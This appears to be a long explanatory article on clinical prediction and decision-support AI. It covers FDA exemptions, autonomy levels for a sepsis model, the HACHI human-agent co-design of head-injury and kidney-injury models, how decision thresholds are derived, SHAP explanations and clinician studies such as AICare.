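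It is sensible to let a system show a single treatment when only one is appropriate, since adding unsuitable ones would help nobody. But this gives developers a good deal of influence, because they are the first to decide that only one is appropriate. A clinician who sees a single answer may be unable to tell whether a colleague would have considered others. The number of options is also a poor measure of who is judging, because a doctor can take the top item on a ranked list without reading the rest.

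Two examples about cardiovascular risk show how the time available for review affects FDA oversight. One program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the level of BNP, a protein that the heart releases under strain. The FDA applies enforcement discretion to this program. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA intends to oversee it as a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, explain that the 24-hour version fails the requirement of independent review. Both versions use the same inputs and a clinician could understand them equally well, so they differ only in how much time she has for the review.

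For similar reasons, an alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device even if it uses only ordinary information from the patient's record. Software that checks hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for deterioration is also a device, and it closely resembles CHARTwatch.

The urgency of a predicted event is an imperfect guide to how much time a clinician has to check the prediction. Clinicians at St. Michael's have time to check their two alerts a day, while a family doctor with a full waiting room may never look into the basis of a ten-year risk. The FDA's rule is cautious about urgent software, since the regulator can examine it before sale if the clinician has no time to do so afterwards. The rule offers less protection against routine software that nobody reviews.

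### One sepsis model at five levels

The US exemption either applies to a piece of software or does not. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale for software that can also prepare orders, communicate with patients and start a series of steps. A system's level depends on who has the authority to carry out an action and whether a person must authorize it in each case.

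Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. It could use the model at any of the five levels:

| Level | What the sepsis model does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows a 14% risk in the patient's record, without advice | Decides whether the number matters and what to do |
| A1, advisory decision support | Sends a message suggesting blood cultures and antibiotics | Decides, and writes any orders herself |
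| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares the orders, with the drug and dose filled in | Authorizes, changes or rejects them for this patient |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Orders blood cultures itself when the risk passes 30%, but nothing else | Helps set the limits in advance and sees each order afterwards |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Orders tests, starts antibiotics, and adjusts drugs and fluids for days as results arrive | Supervises, and steps in if something goes wrong |

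The model's AUC and calibration could be the same in every row, so accuracy alone can't show whether it is an aid or a substitute. Its level depends on the workflow around it.

At A1, the doctor has to choose a drug, but at A2 the software prepares an order that she can approve with a click, without having thought about it. Liu and Liu require the authorization at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Approving the prepared orders for 12 patients at once would not meet this condition.

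Unlike A2, A3 doesn't require approval for each patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, also distinguishes drafting a set of orders from placing it. It recommends human oversight before actions with serious or irreversible consequences, because a review added at the end may be a formality. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI act alone on some cases and support clinicians with others. Such a system would be at about A3 for the cases it handles alone.

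Liu and Liu assign a level to each combination of task and action, so one product can have several levels. The hospital might let the model order blood cultures at A3 but keep antibiotics at A2, since an unnecessary blood test usually does less harm than an unnecessary drug. They also want hospitals to keep a document, which they call an automation scope of practice, that records what each system may do and under what conditions. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* uses the same term for a scheme that sorts tasks by risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the result, and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the context. Under that scheme, the decision to treat sepsis would probably remain with a physician because it is urgent and high-stakes.

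Liu and Liu treat more autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Their scale classifies authority, and they acknowledge that their examples do not show that any delegated action is safe. The FDA is also considering a graded approach for devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), an August discussion paper outlines a framework based on the harm a device's errors could do and on its autonomy, which ranges from displaying a risk score to initiating a set of orders.

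The five levels do not match the current exemption. Under the FDA's guidance, a sepsis message at A1 is a device, while a recommendation about chronic back pain, also at A1, can escape enforcement. While the FDA gives great weight to whether the clinician has time to think, and Liu and Liu to whether the software can act without her, a hospital needs to know both.

### When clinicians accept almost everything

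Liu and Liu describe how a system influences decisions, but they don't use that influence to set the system's level. A message that doctors always obey therefore stays at A1, even if it has become a substitute for their judgment in practice.

A high acceptance rate alone does not prove that a tool has replaced a clinician's judgment. Suppose an advisory tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right. A doctor with perfect judgment who uses the tool as an aid accepts those 950 and rejects the other 50, so her acceptance rate is 95%. A colleague who substitutes the tool for his own judgment reads none of the recommendations and rejects one in 20 at random. His acceptance rate is also 95%, but he follows about 47 or 48 of the 50 wrong recommendations and rejects about as many right ones.

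To tell an aid from a substitute, a hospital has to look at what clinicians do when the tool is wrong. This becomes harder as the tool improves. If 995 of 1,000 recommendations were right, the hospital would have only five errors to study, and at two recommendations a day, collecting them would take more than 16 months. By then, staff might have learned from experience that checking rarely finds an error. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* points out that existing frameworks do not clearly define what level of review remains meaningful as AI takes on more, and argues that requiring a human in the loop is not enough.

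Doctors can reasonably rely on some information without checking it. They accept nearly every potassium result from the laboratory, but this does not replace their judgment, because they still have to decide what to do with the result. If they accept advice to start an antibiotic, that decision is already made. Other people also check the laboratory's work. The FDA treats software that calculates a potassium level from an instrument's signal as a medical device, so doctors' trust in the result does not have to rest on their own review.

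An advisory tool becomes a substitute for judgment in cases where the clinician would have followed it whatever she found at the bedside. The same tool can therefore aid one doctor's judgment and replace another's on the same shift. Patients may benefit if the tool makes better decisions than the doctor would have. But the hospital should then evaluate it as a substitute, by measuring how often it is right on its own and how much harm its errors do, and should not count the doctor's signature as a second safeguard.

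The US exemption does not require reassessment when clinicians' habits change. It depends on whether the software is intended to enable clinicians to review its recommendations independently, not on whether they do so. The government can withdraw the exemption if it finds that a program is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but it would first need evidence of how clinicians use the program, and acceptance rates alone are not enough.

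## How can clinicians shape a prediction model while it is being built?

Clinicians can override a prediction they disagree with, but by then other people have chosen the outcome the model predicts, its decision threshold, and its features (the facts about the patient that it uses). A nurse who thinks the model predicts the wrong outcome can only keep ignoring its predictions. Changing what the model predicts requires new data and retraining, so developers who want clinicians' judgment have to ask for it early.

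Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, consulted clinicians about a tool for HIV care after its prediction model had already been built. The model, which had an AUC of 0.851, predicts when treatment will stop controlling the virus. Shown a mock-up of the software, 16 clinicians in South Carolina looked first for the laboratory results they use every day, but they also wanted the model to consider homelessness, insurance and family support. One explained that homeless patients have nowhere to receive their medicine. Following this advice would mean finding data on housing and retraining the model.

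A poorly chosen outcome harms a model more than a missing feature does. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on detecting heart attacks and related conditions from heart tracings, points out that developers often can't observe the illness they want to detect, so they use a recorded substitute. If access to care or treatment influences the substitute, a model can predict the substitute accurately and still be wrong about the illness.

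If doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma after cardiac arrest, nobody can find out whether she would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) fills in such missing outcomes with specialists' estimates of what would have happened. The specialists can be wrong and can disagree with each other, and a model that matches their estimates better may do worse on patients whose outcomes are known. The paper argues that developers should settle this trade-off by asking which mistakes would harm patients more.

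### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on the same pneumonia records to predict which patients were likely to die, hoping that doctors could use the predictions to decide whom to admit to hospital. A neural network was the most accurate. A less accurate model consisted of rules that people could read. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the project, this model produced the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

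At the next project meeting, the doctors said the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia that they usually admitted patients with both at once, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The model had correctly learned what happens to people with asthma who get aggressive care, but the hospital would have used it to decide who gets that care. According to *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), the model would have moved patients with asthma down the list for admission if nobody had inspected it.

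The neural network gave no such warning. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, thinks the network had probably learned the same pattern. In a talk, he asked what other bad patterns it might contain that had not appeared in the rules (Caruana, 2017).

Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a more accurate kind of interpretable model, meaning a model whose whole calculation a person can read and check. They trained it on 14,199 pneumonia patients. A generalized additive model, as statisticians call this kind, has a separate curve for each feature. It reads the patient's value off each curve and adds the results:

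score = starting value + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

A standard formula then turns the score into a probability. Caruana and colleagues' version also includes terms for some pairs of features. It learned the asthma pattern too, and anyone who looks at the asthma term can see that a "yes" lowers the score. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) reports that heart disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. He adds that the same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what happens to patients under usual care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

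Because the model adds its terms together, a doctor can correct the asthma term without changing the others. Alternatively, *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a missing feature that is closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model, after which asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. But if that feature is how intensively doctors treated each patient, nobody will know its value when a new patient arrives.

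Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built an editor that lets physicians correct a model without writing code. A physician on the team trained a sepsis model on the records of 26,564 children and then used the editor on it. The model predicted whether a child was treated for sepsis, so it learned doctors' decisions as well as the disease. Its predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician worried that the model might miss a seriously ill child in that range and flattened the dip, commenting that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

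The editor shows how each change affects accuracy, overall and for groups such as girls. It also keeps a history of edits so that users can explain and undo them. These features cannot show that an edit is right, because the old records contain the pattern the physician wants to remove. Raising the predicted risk for patients with asthma would make the pneumonia model fit those records less well, so its AUC could fall even as it became safer to use.

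### HACHI's two loops

The pneumonia researchers had a table of ready-made features, but much of what clinicians know about a patient is in their written notes, which could yield an almost unlimited number of features. For smoking alone, a feature could record whether the patient smokes now, has ever smoked or is trying to quit.

HACHI, short for Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments, is the method that Feng and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used to build their five-question model for head injuries. Its inner loop is the work of an AI agent, here a language model that can also run statistical software. The agent goes through these steps:

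1. It reads every patient's notes and lists short phrases that describe the patient.
2. It finds out which phrases are associated with the outcome. From these and its medical knowledge, it proposes yes-or-no questions, which the method calls concepts.
3. It answers each proposed question for every patient, using the notes.
4. It tries each question in place of one in the current model, and keeps the best replacement if predictions improve for patients it did not train on.

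The agent then repeats the process for the next question in the model. The model is a logistic regression, which adds a fixed number of points for each "yes" and converts the total into a probability.

The clinical team controls the outer loop. After each run, clinicians and data scientists review the chosen questions, the agent's answers for individual patients and the cases the model got wrong. They can then rewrite the agent's instructions, remove unsuitable patients or change how the software selects questions, and start another run. Each review took one to two hours. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) reports a total of under eight hours per model, for a process that often takes months.

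### Four rounds on head injuries

Doctors who see a child after a blow to the head must decide whether to order a CT scan. The scan can reveal a brain injury, but its radiation can cause cancer. Feng and colleagues formed a team of one pediatric emergency clinician, a data analyst and three data scientists to work on this problem. They collected data on 400 children with a traumatic brain injury and 400 without one from two campuses of a children's hospital, in Oakland and at Mission Bay in San Francisco, between 2014 and 2024. They tried to exclude anything written after a scan.

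They were surprised that the first model had an AUC of 0.92, and they found that two of its five questions were faulty. One was about a "brain bleed", which doctors usually discover only from the scan. This is data leakage, where a model learns from information that nobody will have when it makes a real prediction. Half of these patients had come from another hospital with a diagnosis or scan results. In other cases, notes that should have predated the scan mentioned its results.

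The other faulty question was whether the notes mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. The model was using the fact that someone had recorded a score, regardless of its value. The team told the agent to ask only about the patient's condition. They also removed the children whose results had leaked, which left 304 children with an injury. On the cleaned data, the first model's AUC fell to 0.88.

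Round 2 reached 0.90 with questions that all made clinical sense, but a normal coma score in a child aged two or older raised the predicted risk instead of lowering it. The first model had a similar problem: it treated the absence of seizures as a sign of injury. So for round 3, the team allowed a question into the model only if it moved the risk in the direction the language model predicted from medical knowledge.

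Round 3 kept the AUC of 0.90, and every question now affected the prediction in the right direction. The team checked the campuses separately and found an AUC of 0.93 in Oakland but only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland, a trauma center that receives more severe cases, had supplied three times as many patients. Loss of consciousness, the strongest predictor, predicted outcomes well in Oakland but poorly at Mission Bay. In round 4, the team gave the two campuses equal weight, and the AUC rose to 0.86 at Mission Bay while staying at 0.93 in Oakland. The preprint by Feng and colleagues reported 0.80 for Mission Bay, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

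The final model, with an overall AUC of 0.91, fits in a small table:

| Does the child have... | Points | Effect of a "yes" on the odds of injury |
|---|---|---|
| loss of consciousness? | 1.58 | × 4.9 |
| altered mental status? | 0.73 | × 2.1 |
| a headache? | 0.25 | × 1.3 |
| head trauma? | 0.08 | × 1.1 |
| a normal gait? | −0.22 | × 0.8 |

The question about head trauma is useful even in a study of head injuries, because in about 5% of cases nobody had seen an accident and staff only suspected one. A doctor can also see what the model leaves out. If she feels a skull fracture in a patient, she knows the model does not include it and can raise her estimate.

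Feng and colleagues compared the result with PECARN, the most widely used rule for deciding which children to scan. They also had OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches medical literature, list risk factors once, with no later refinement. For a fair comparison, they set the models to catch about 90% of injured children:

| Model | AUC | Injured children flagged | Uninjured children left unflagged |
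|---|---|---|---|
| HACHI, round 4 | 0.91 | 91% | 81% |
| OpenEvidence list | 0.85 | 91% | 64% |
| PECARN | 0.75 | 94% | 56% |

Out of 1,000 uninjured children, HACHI's model would flag about 190 for a scan and PECARN about 440. The preprint's margins of error are wide enough that the number could be as high as 450 for HACHI and as low as 390 for PECARN.

The comparison also puts PECARN at a disadvantage. Its developers wanted to identify children at very low risk of clinically important brain injuries, so they designed it to miss almost no such injuries and accepted many needless scans. A rule that misses 9 in 100 injured children would probably be unacceptable for that purpose, however many scans it saved. HACHI's outcome, by contrast, was any recorded diagnosis of traumatic brain injury. Clinicians also normally apply PECARN while examining the child, but here a language model had to find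 the answers in notes.

### Kidney injury after surgery

A second team, which included an anesthesiologist, used HACHI to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the week after general surgery. They selected 800 patients who developed it and 800 who did not, and asked HACHI for a model with ten questions from the anesthesia notes written before the operation.

The first attempt had an AUC of only 0.60. The standard instructions told the agent to focus on the patient's characteristics, and the team noticed that it was ignoring the operation, which often matters more. Once the agent could also ask about surgery, the AUC rose to 0.70. The team then worried that two clinicians might answer a question about "high-risk surgery" differently. In round 3, they required each question to include examples, such as major abdominal surgery or an expected blood loss above 500 ml,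 and asked the agent to consider medication too. The AUC rose to 0.73. On the same patients, an established risk score had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66, and a list of 30 factors from OpenEvidence had an AUC of 0.70.

The team also tested each model on later patients, from April to December 2024. The AUCs were 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76 for the three rounds, compared with 0.67 for the alternatives. The clinicians' point about surgery therefore led to a large improvement that lasted into the later period. The third round did not improve predictions for these patients, but its clearer questions may still help clinicians answer consistently.

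Even the final model raises many false alarms. When set to catch 92% of kidney injuries in the first group of patients, it also flagged 69% of the patients who had no injury. It may also have learned from an unrepresentative group, since the study included only patients who had a kidney blood test in the week after surgery, and doctors may skip that test when someone is recovering well.

### How much credit do the clinicians deserve?

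Feng and colleagues argue that an automated process would have missed the leakage, the clue from note-writing and the gap between campuses. Their evidence is the improvement between rounds, but they did not test what would happen if an AI reviewed the results instead of people. Current language models would probably recognize that doctors find brain bleeds on scans. Feng and colleagues' checklist of common failures, written for human teams, could equally serve as instructions for an AI reviewer.

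The sign check had already used a language model for part of the review. It would have caught the asthma rule, but an unexpected sign can be correct, because a question's points describe its effect when the answers to the other questions stay the same. An unexpected sign can also be the only visible evidence of a problem in the data. The pneumonia doctors learned how treatment had distorted their records because they saw the asthma rule and asked about it. An automatic filter would have deleted the rule before the meeting, and the same distortion could have remained in related features, such as inhaler use.

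The decision about the campuses depends less on who is better at finding errors. In *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, including members of the HACHI team, describe it as driven by values and say that no purely automated system would have made it. An AI could easily suggest equal weights, but if another model improved at one campus only by getting worse at the other, someone responsible for both groups of children would have to decide whether to accept that.

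Sivaraman and colleagues also think the team could have caught the leakage earlier if everyone could have seen when each note was written. They point out that clinicians can change the agent's general instructions but can't directly edit the definition of a question. Tempo, another system they worked on, makes the earlier step of extracting data easier to inspect. It writes requests to the hospital's database in a short, readable language, so a clinician could question a choice like CHARTwatch's six-hour averages before training begins. Language models were also 2.5 times as likely to write a correct request in this language as in SQL, the standard database language.

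Both HACHI studies used old records from a single academic medical center, and the preprint acknowledges that a different team might have arrived at different questions. The reviewers also saw each model's results on the held-out test patients before planning the next round, which can make the final scores too optimistic. The head injury study had no later group of patients to check this. UCSF plans to test the models in real clinical settings but has not yet done so.

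Co-design also gives influence to very few people. One emergency clinician helped shape the head-injury model, and any colleagues who use it will have to work with the choices made then. They can at least see what those choices were, because they can read the model in full.

### Do readable models predict less accurately?

Caruana and colleagues opened their 2015 paper with the standard objection that the most accurate methods usually can't be interpreted, and interpretable ones are often significantly less accurate. They designed their additive model to avoid this trade-off, and Wang and colleagues consider such models as accurate as complex ones. Feng and colleagues likewise found that more complex formulas did no better than their simple sums for either condition.

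Other studies have found that simpler models are slightly less accurate. Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, predicted deaths within a year among 30,021 Swedish patients with heart failure. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.786, and a more complex method that combines many decision trees had 0.804. In 1,000 pairs of patients, each with one who died and one who survived, the more complex method would give the higher risk to the patient who died in about 18 more pairs than logistic regression would.

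*ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) tested a language model that predicts deaths in intensive care from answers to 50 readable questions instead of the full notes. The best AUCs were 0.86 to 0.87, down from 0.88 to 0.89 with the full notes. Doctors could check the answers but not how the model combined them, so the drop reflects only the switch to readable inputs.

These losses are smaller than the 0.04 by which leakage and other flaws in the data had inflated HACHI's first result. A hospital that chose the model with the highest AUC could easily have chosen the one with the worst error. So for data like these, accuracy is a weak reason to give up a model that clinicians can read. It is a much stronger reason for X-rays and heart tracings, where a single pixel or voltage means nothing to a doctor. For those data, developers usually rely on post hoc explanations, which a separate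 method produces after the prediction.

### Where the threshold comes from

A decision threshold follows from the benefit and the harm of acting. Let *p* be the patient's risk, *B* the benefit of treating someone who needs it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment has an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*, so it is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

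Collecting the terms with *p* on one side gives *p*(*H* + *B*) > *H*, and therefore

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Among 100 patients with a 10% risk, ten would gain nine units each and 90 would lose one unit each, so the gains and losses cancel out. A benefit four times the harm gives a threshold of 20%, and a benefit 19 times the harm gives 5%.

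Research can estimate how many cancers CT scans cause and how many children die of untreated brain injuries, but people still have to judge how many needless scans are worth accepting to find one injury sooner. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, which derives the same formula, says the ratio of harm to benefit is typically subjective.

Whether a model is worth using can depend on this ratio. The screening model from the earlier example flagged 16 patients with the condition and 98 without it. If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the 98 needless treatments cancel out about 11 of the 16 useful ones, and the model does some good. If the benefit is only four times the harm, they cancel out more than 24, and the ward would be better off treating nobody. Statisticians call this balance net benefit. According to *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine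 Learning Classifiers*, a treatment threshold implies a ratio of harms even if nobody has discussed one.

Yu and colleagues' heart failure model, which was intended to identify patients for home care, shows how poorly a threshold can match clinicians' values. The developers set the threshold at 25% because that gave the best F1 score, a statistic that balances missed cases against false alarms without considering how either affects patients. By the formula, a 25% threshold implies that the benefit is three times the harm. Separately, the project's clinicians agreed on illustrative costs for each kind of result. In their figures, home care improves quality of life and saves money even for patients whom the model wrongly flags. Adding up these costs would put the threshold at zero and assign every patient to home care. Either the clinicians' figures left out an important harm or the threshold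 was far too high, and an early discussion between clinicians and developers could have settled which.

The formula also requires calibrated probabilities. HACHI's teams deliberately collected about as many patients with the condition as without it, a much higher proportion of cases than a hospital would normally see, so the raw probabilities are much too high. Before anyone applied a 10% threshold to the head-injury model, the developers would have to adjust its probabilities to reflect how common brain injuries are among the children who arrive at the hospital.

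### Who should choose it?

Data scientists can calculate how many cases a ward would miss and how many false alarms it would get at each possible threshold. Choosing a threshold then requires no statistical skill, and the people who live with the consequences and those accountable for them should make the choice.

When a patient would receive both the benefit and the harm of a treatment, as with a preventive drug, she should usually decide whether to take it. Two people with the same small risk of a stroke may disagree about whether avoiding it is worth taking a daily pill. A clinician can explain the likely effects and help each of them choose, but a threshold built into the software would impose the same choice on both.

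All alerts on a ward have to use the same threshold because the same nurses respond to them. Each unnecessary check takes time from another patient, so no individual's preference can determine the threshold. A committee of clinicians and patients, like the one suggested earlier, is better placed to set it than the developers or the hospital's finance department, which would be affected more directly by the cost of extra checks than by the harm of a missed case.

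The committee has to distinguish a risk threshold from a limit on false alerts. Clinicians at St. Michael's asked for at most two false alerts per true one, a limit that applies to all the alerts together. A threshold is the lowest predicted risk that triggers an alert. With a threshold of 10%, nine out of ten patients right at the threshold would be false alarms, but the alerts as a whole could still meet the clinicians' limit if most flagged patients were at much higher risk. The committee should also record the ratio of benefit to harm behind its choice, so that a doctor whose patient dreads another stay in intensive care knows which assumption doesn't fit that patient and in which direction to adjust.

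## What must a clinician see in order to judge a prediction?

A doctor who knows why an alert fires at 10% still has to judge whether the prediction is right for a particular patient, using only what the screen shows. Developers have mostly tried to show how the model reached its result, but clinicians usually put other things first when researchers ask what they want.

### What clinicians ask for

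In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026) describe three days in a heart-surgery intensive care unit in November 2023. They watched staff work and interviewed 14 of them about planned software to predict complications such as stroke and kidney injury. Staff wanted to know the software's purpose. One nurse asked, "What am I trusting it for?" Another wanted to know what to do about a prediction, such as whether to draw blood or give more medication. A physician found a fast-rising score more worrying than a high score that was falling, and so wanted to see the trend. Staff also wanted the main reasons for a prediction, which Barry and colleagues suggest showing only on request to avoid cluttering the screen.

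Clinicians also cared whether a model was relevant to their own patients. The unit already had a sepsis model but rarely used it. Staff thought it confused sepsis with cardiogenic shock, in which a failing heart pumps too little blood, a common problem after heart surgery. They needed to know whether anyone had tested the model on patients like theirs, and a list of the factors behind its predictions would not have resolved that concern.

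Mingels (2026) found a similar difference in interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance measures.

All 57 clinicians who answered a survey at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta rated transparency as important or very important, which seems to conflict with what the Dutch clinicians said (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*). Eleven clinicians also compared mock alerts that recommended a different intravenous fluid. Seven preferred a full explanation with a link to the supporting study, and two wanted a brief message with the link. The mock alerts differed in several ways, so the reason for these choices is uncertain. But a link to a study offers evidence that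 the treatment works, which is closer to what the Dutch clinicians wanted than to an explanation of the model's calculation.

Clinicians' preferences are also an unreliable guide to what a display should contain. When Barry and colleagues asked staff how certain an alert should be, answers ranged from 75% to almost 100%. By the formula for decision thresholds, acting only above a 75% risk makes sense if a needless alert does three times as much harm as a useful one does good. That can hardly be true of a stroke warning that takes a few minutes of a nurse's time. The answers probably reflected how tired the staff were of alarms. In addition, 79% of the Emory clinicians said that understanding an AI's output increases their trust, but greater trust helps patients only when the output is right.

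### What a SHAP value means

Developers of complex models often explain predictions with feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the prediction. One of the most widely used methods is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings fairly among the players.

SHAP starts from the model's average score for a reference group of patients. It then adds the current patient's details one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. The change can depend on which details have already been added, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. Lactate, for example, builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. If adding a patient's lactate result raises the score by 1.1 in half of the orders and by 0.7 in the other half, its SHAP value is +0.9.

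For risk models, the contributions often add up on the log-odds scale. A risk of 10% means odds of 10 to 90, or 0.111, and the natural logarithm of 0.111 is −2.20. Suppose this is the baseline and the model uses three facts about a patient:

| | Contribution | Score so far | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.20 | 10% |
| Lactate | +0.9 | −1.30 | 21% |
| Age | +0.4 | −0.90 | 29% |
| Blood pressure | −0.2 | −1.10 | 25% |

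The model predicts a risk of about 25% for this patient. A contribution of +0.9 multiplies the odds by about 2.5, but its effect in percentage points depends on the order in which contributions are added. Lactate raises the predicted risk from 10% to 21% if it is added first, and from 12% to 25% if it is added last.

These numbers can help a doctor who knows something the model does not include. For example, a seizure briefly raises lactate. If the patient had a seizure just before the blood test, the doctor can see that the prediction rests mainly on a misleading result.

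However, the numbers describe the model's calculation, not the patient's disease. They do not show that lactate is making the patient ill, or that lowering it would lower her risk. For the pneumonia model, SHAP would probably have given asthma a negative contribution, which is true of the model but dangerous to read as a fact about asthma. The −0.2 for blood pressure could mislead in the same way, because a normal reading is not reassuring if a drug is holding up the patient's blood pressure.

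A clinician also cannot tell from the contributions that the prediction is badly calibrated. If the true risk for patients like this one were 5%, the three numbers would still add up to 25%.

### Turning the numbers into prose

Few clinicians think in log-odds, so some developers pass the contributions to a language model and ask it for a written explanation. Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, built such a pipeline from the records of 197 patients. A conventional model predicts whether a patient will have poor pain control after abdominal surgery. The language model, which has no part in the prediction, then receives the patient's details, the predicted probability and each detail's contribution, and writes an explanation for the clinician.

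Their contributions approximate SHAP values. The software replaces one detail with a randomly shuffled value and measures how much the prediction changes, without averaging over all the orders in which details could be added. The results therefore need not add up to the prediction. The text that a clinician reads paraphrases these approximate values.

A language model's paraphrase can introduce errors that a bar chart of contributions can't. It might turn "lactate, +0.9" into a statement that the patient's tissues lack oxygen and she needs fluids, adding a diagnosis and a treatment that the risk model didn't calculate. It might also explain away the negative contribution for asthma by writing that people with asthma seek help early and so do better. The pneumonia project's doctors noticed the problem because the pattern looked strange, and a fluent explanation could make it look reasonable.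 Software can check the numbers in a paraphrase against the record, but the implied causes are much harder to check.

### AICare

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, a display that offers much of what clinicians request. It plots a patient's predicted risk across all visits. A list beside the graph gives each risk factor an importance score, and clicking on a factor adds its history to the graph. A language model writes a summary with advice, and a separate page compares the patient with others. The importance scores come from attention, a part of the neural network that gives more weight to some inputs than to others, rather than from SHAP. They run from 0 to 1, so a score alone doesn't show whether a factor raised or lowered the risk.

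Sixteen clinicians at hospitals in China each assessed ten real, anonymized cases, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same records. Nine used AICare first and seven used it second. The kidney specialists, nurses and trainees judged whether dialysis patients would die within a year, and the obstetricians judged the risk of premature birth in women carrying more than one baby. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included cases that the model got wrong.

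| | Clinicians measured | Static summary | AICare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 |
| Seconds per case | 12 | 113 | 118 |
| Correct assessments | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The changes in workload and confidence were statistically significant, but those in time and accuracy were not. Eight clinicians each assessed five cases per condition, and correct answers rose from 25 out of 40 to 29. Clinicians became more confident without clear evidence that they had become more accurate. AI may also have contributed little to the lower workload, because the static summary had no interactive charts. Plain graphs of the patients' test results might have helped almost as much.

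Senior and junior clinicians used the display differently. In the screen recordings, the nine seniors inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as the three juniors, and moved more often between the patient's history and current results. Seniors took longer with AICare than without it, averaging 132 seconds per case instead of 114, while the juniors' average fell from 111 seconds to 75. Zhu and colleagues conclude that seniors tested the AI's reasoning and that juniors used the display to support their own.

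Another possible explanation for the juniors' behavior is that they simply looked at the curve and accepted it, a danger that Zhu and colleagues also discuss. In the accuracy test, juniors' correct answers fell from 11 of 15 to 9 of 15 with AICare, while seniors' rose from 14 of 25 to 20 of 25. With only three juniors and five seniors, neither change is reliable, but a larger trial should test whether the same screen could help experts and mislead beginners.

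Some clinicians caught errors. The written summary flagged a digestive disease for a patient whose record had a zero in that field, and a chief physician said such contradictions were a reason not to trust the system. Another clinician objected to the weight given to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function. A third, who usually looked at albumin and potassium, said the emphasis on sodium and a hormone had broadened her thinking. All three were reacting to explanations that looked odd. A clinician would have much less to react to if a wrong prediction came with an explanation that looked ordinary.

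### Do explanations expose errors?

To learn what clinicians need to see in order to judge a prediction, researchers have to show them predictions known to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

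Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps, colored overlays marking the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a prediction. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations from imperfect AI, calls such maps the prevailing form of interpretability in medical imaging.

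| | Change from the 73% baseline accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models, a difference that could be due to chance. Even at the top of the margin of error, they would have recovered about 7.

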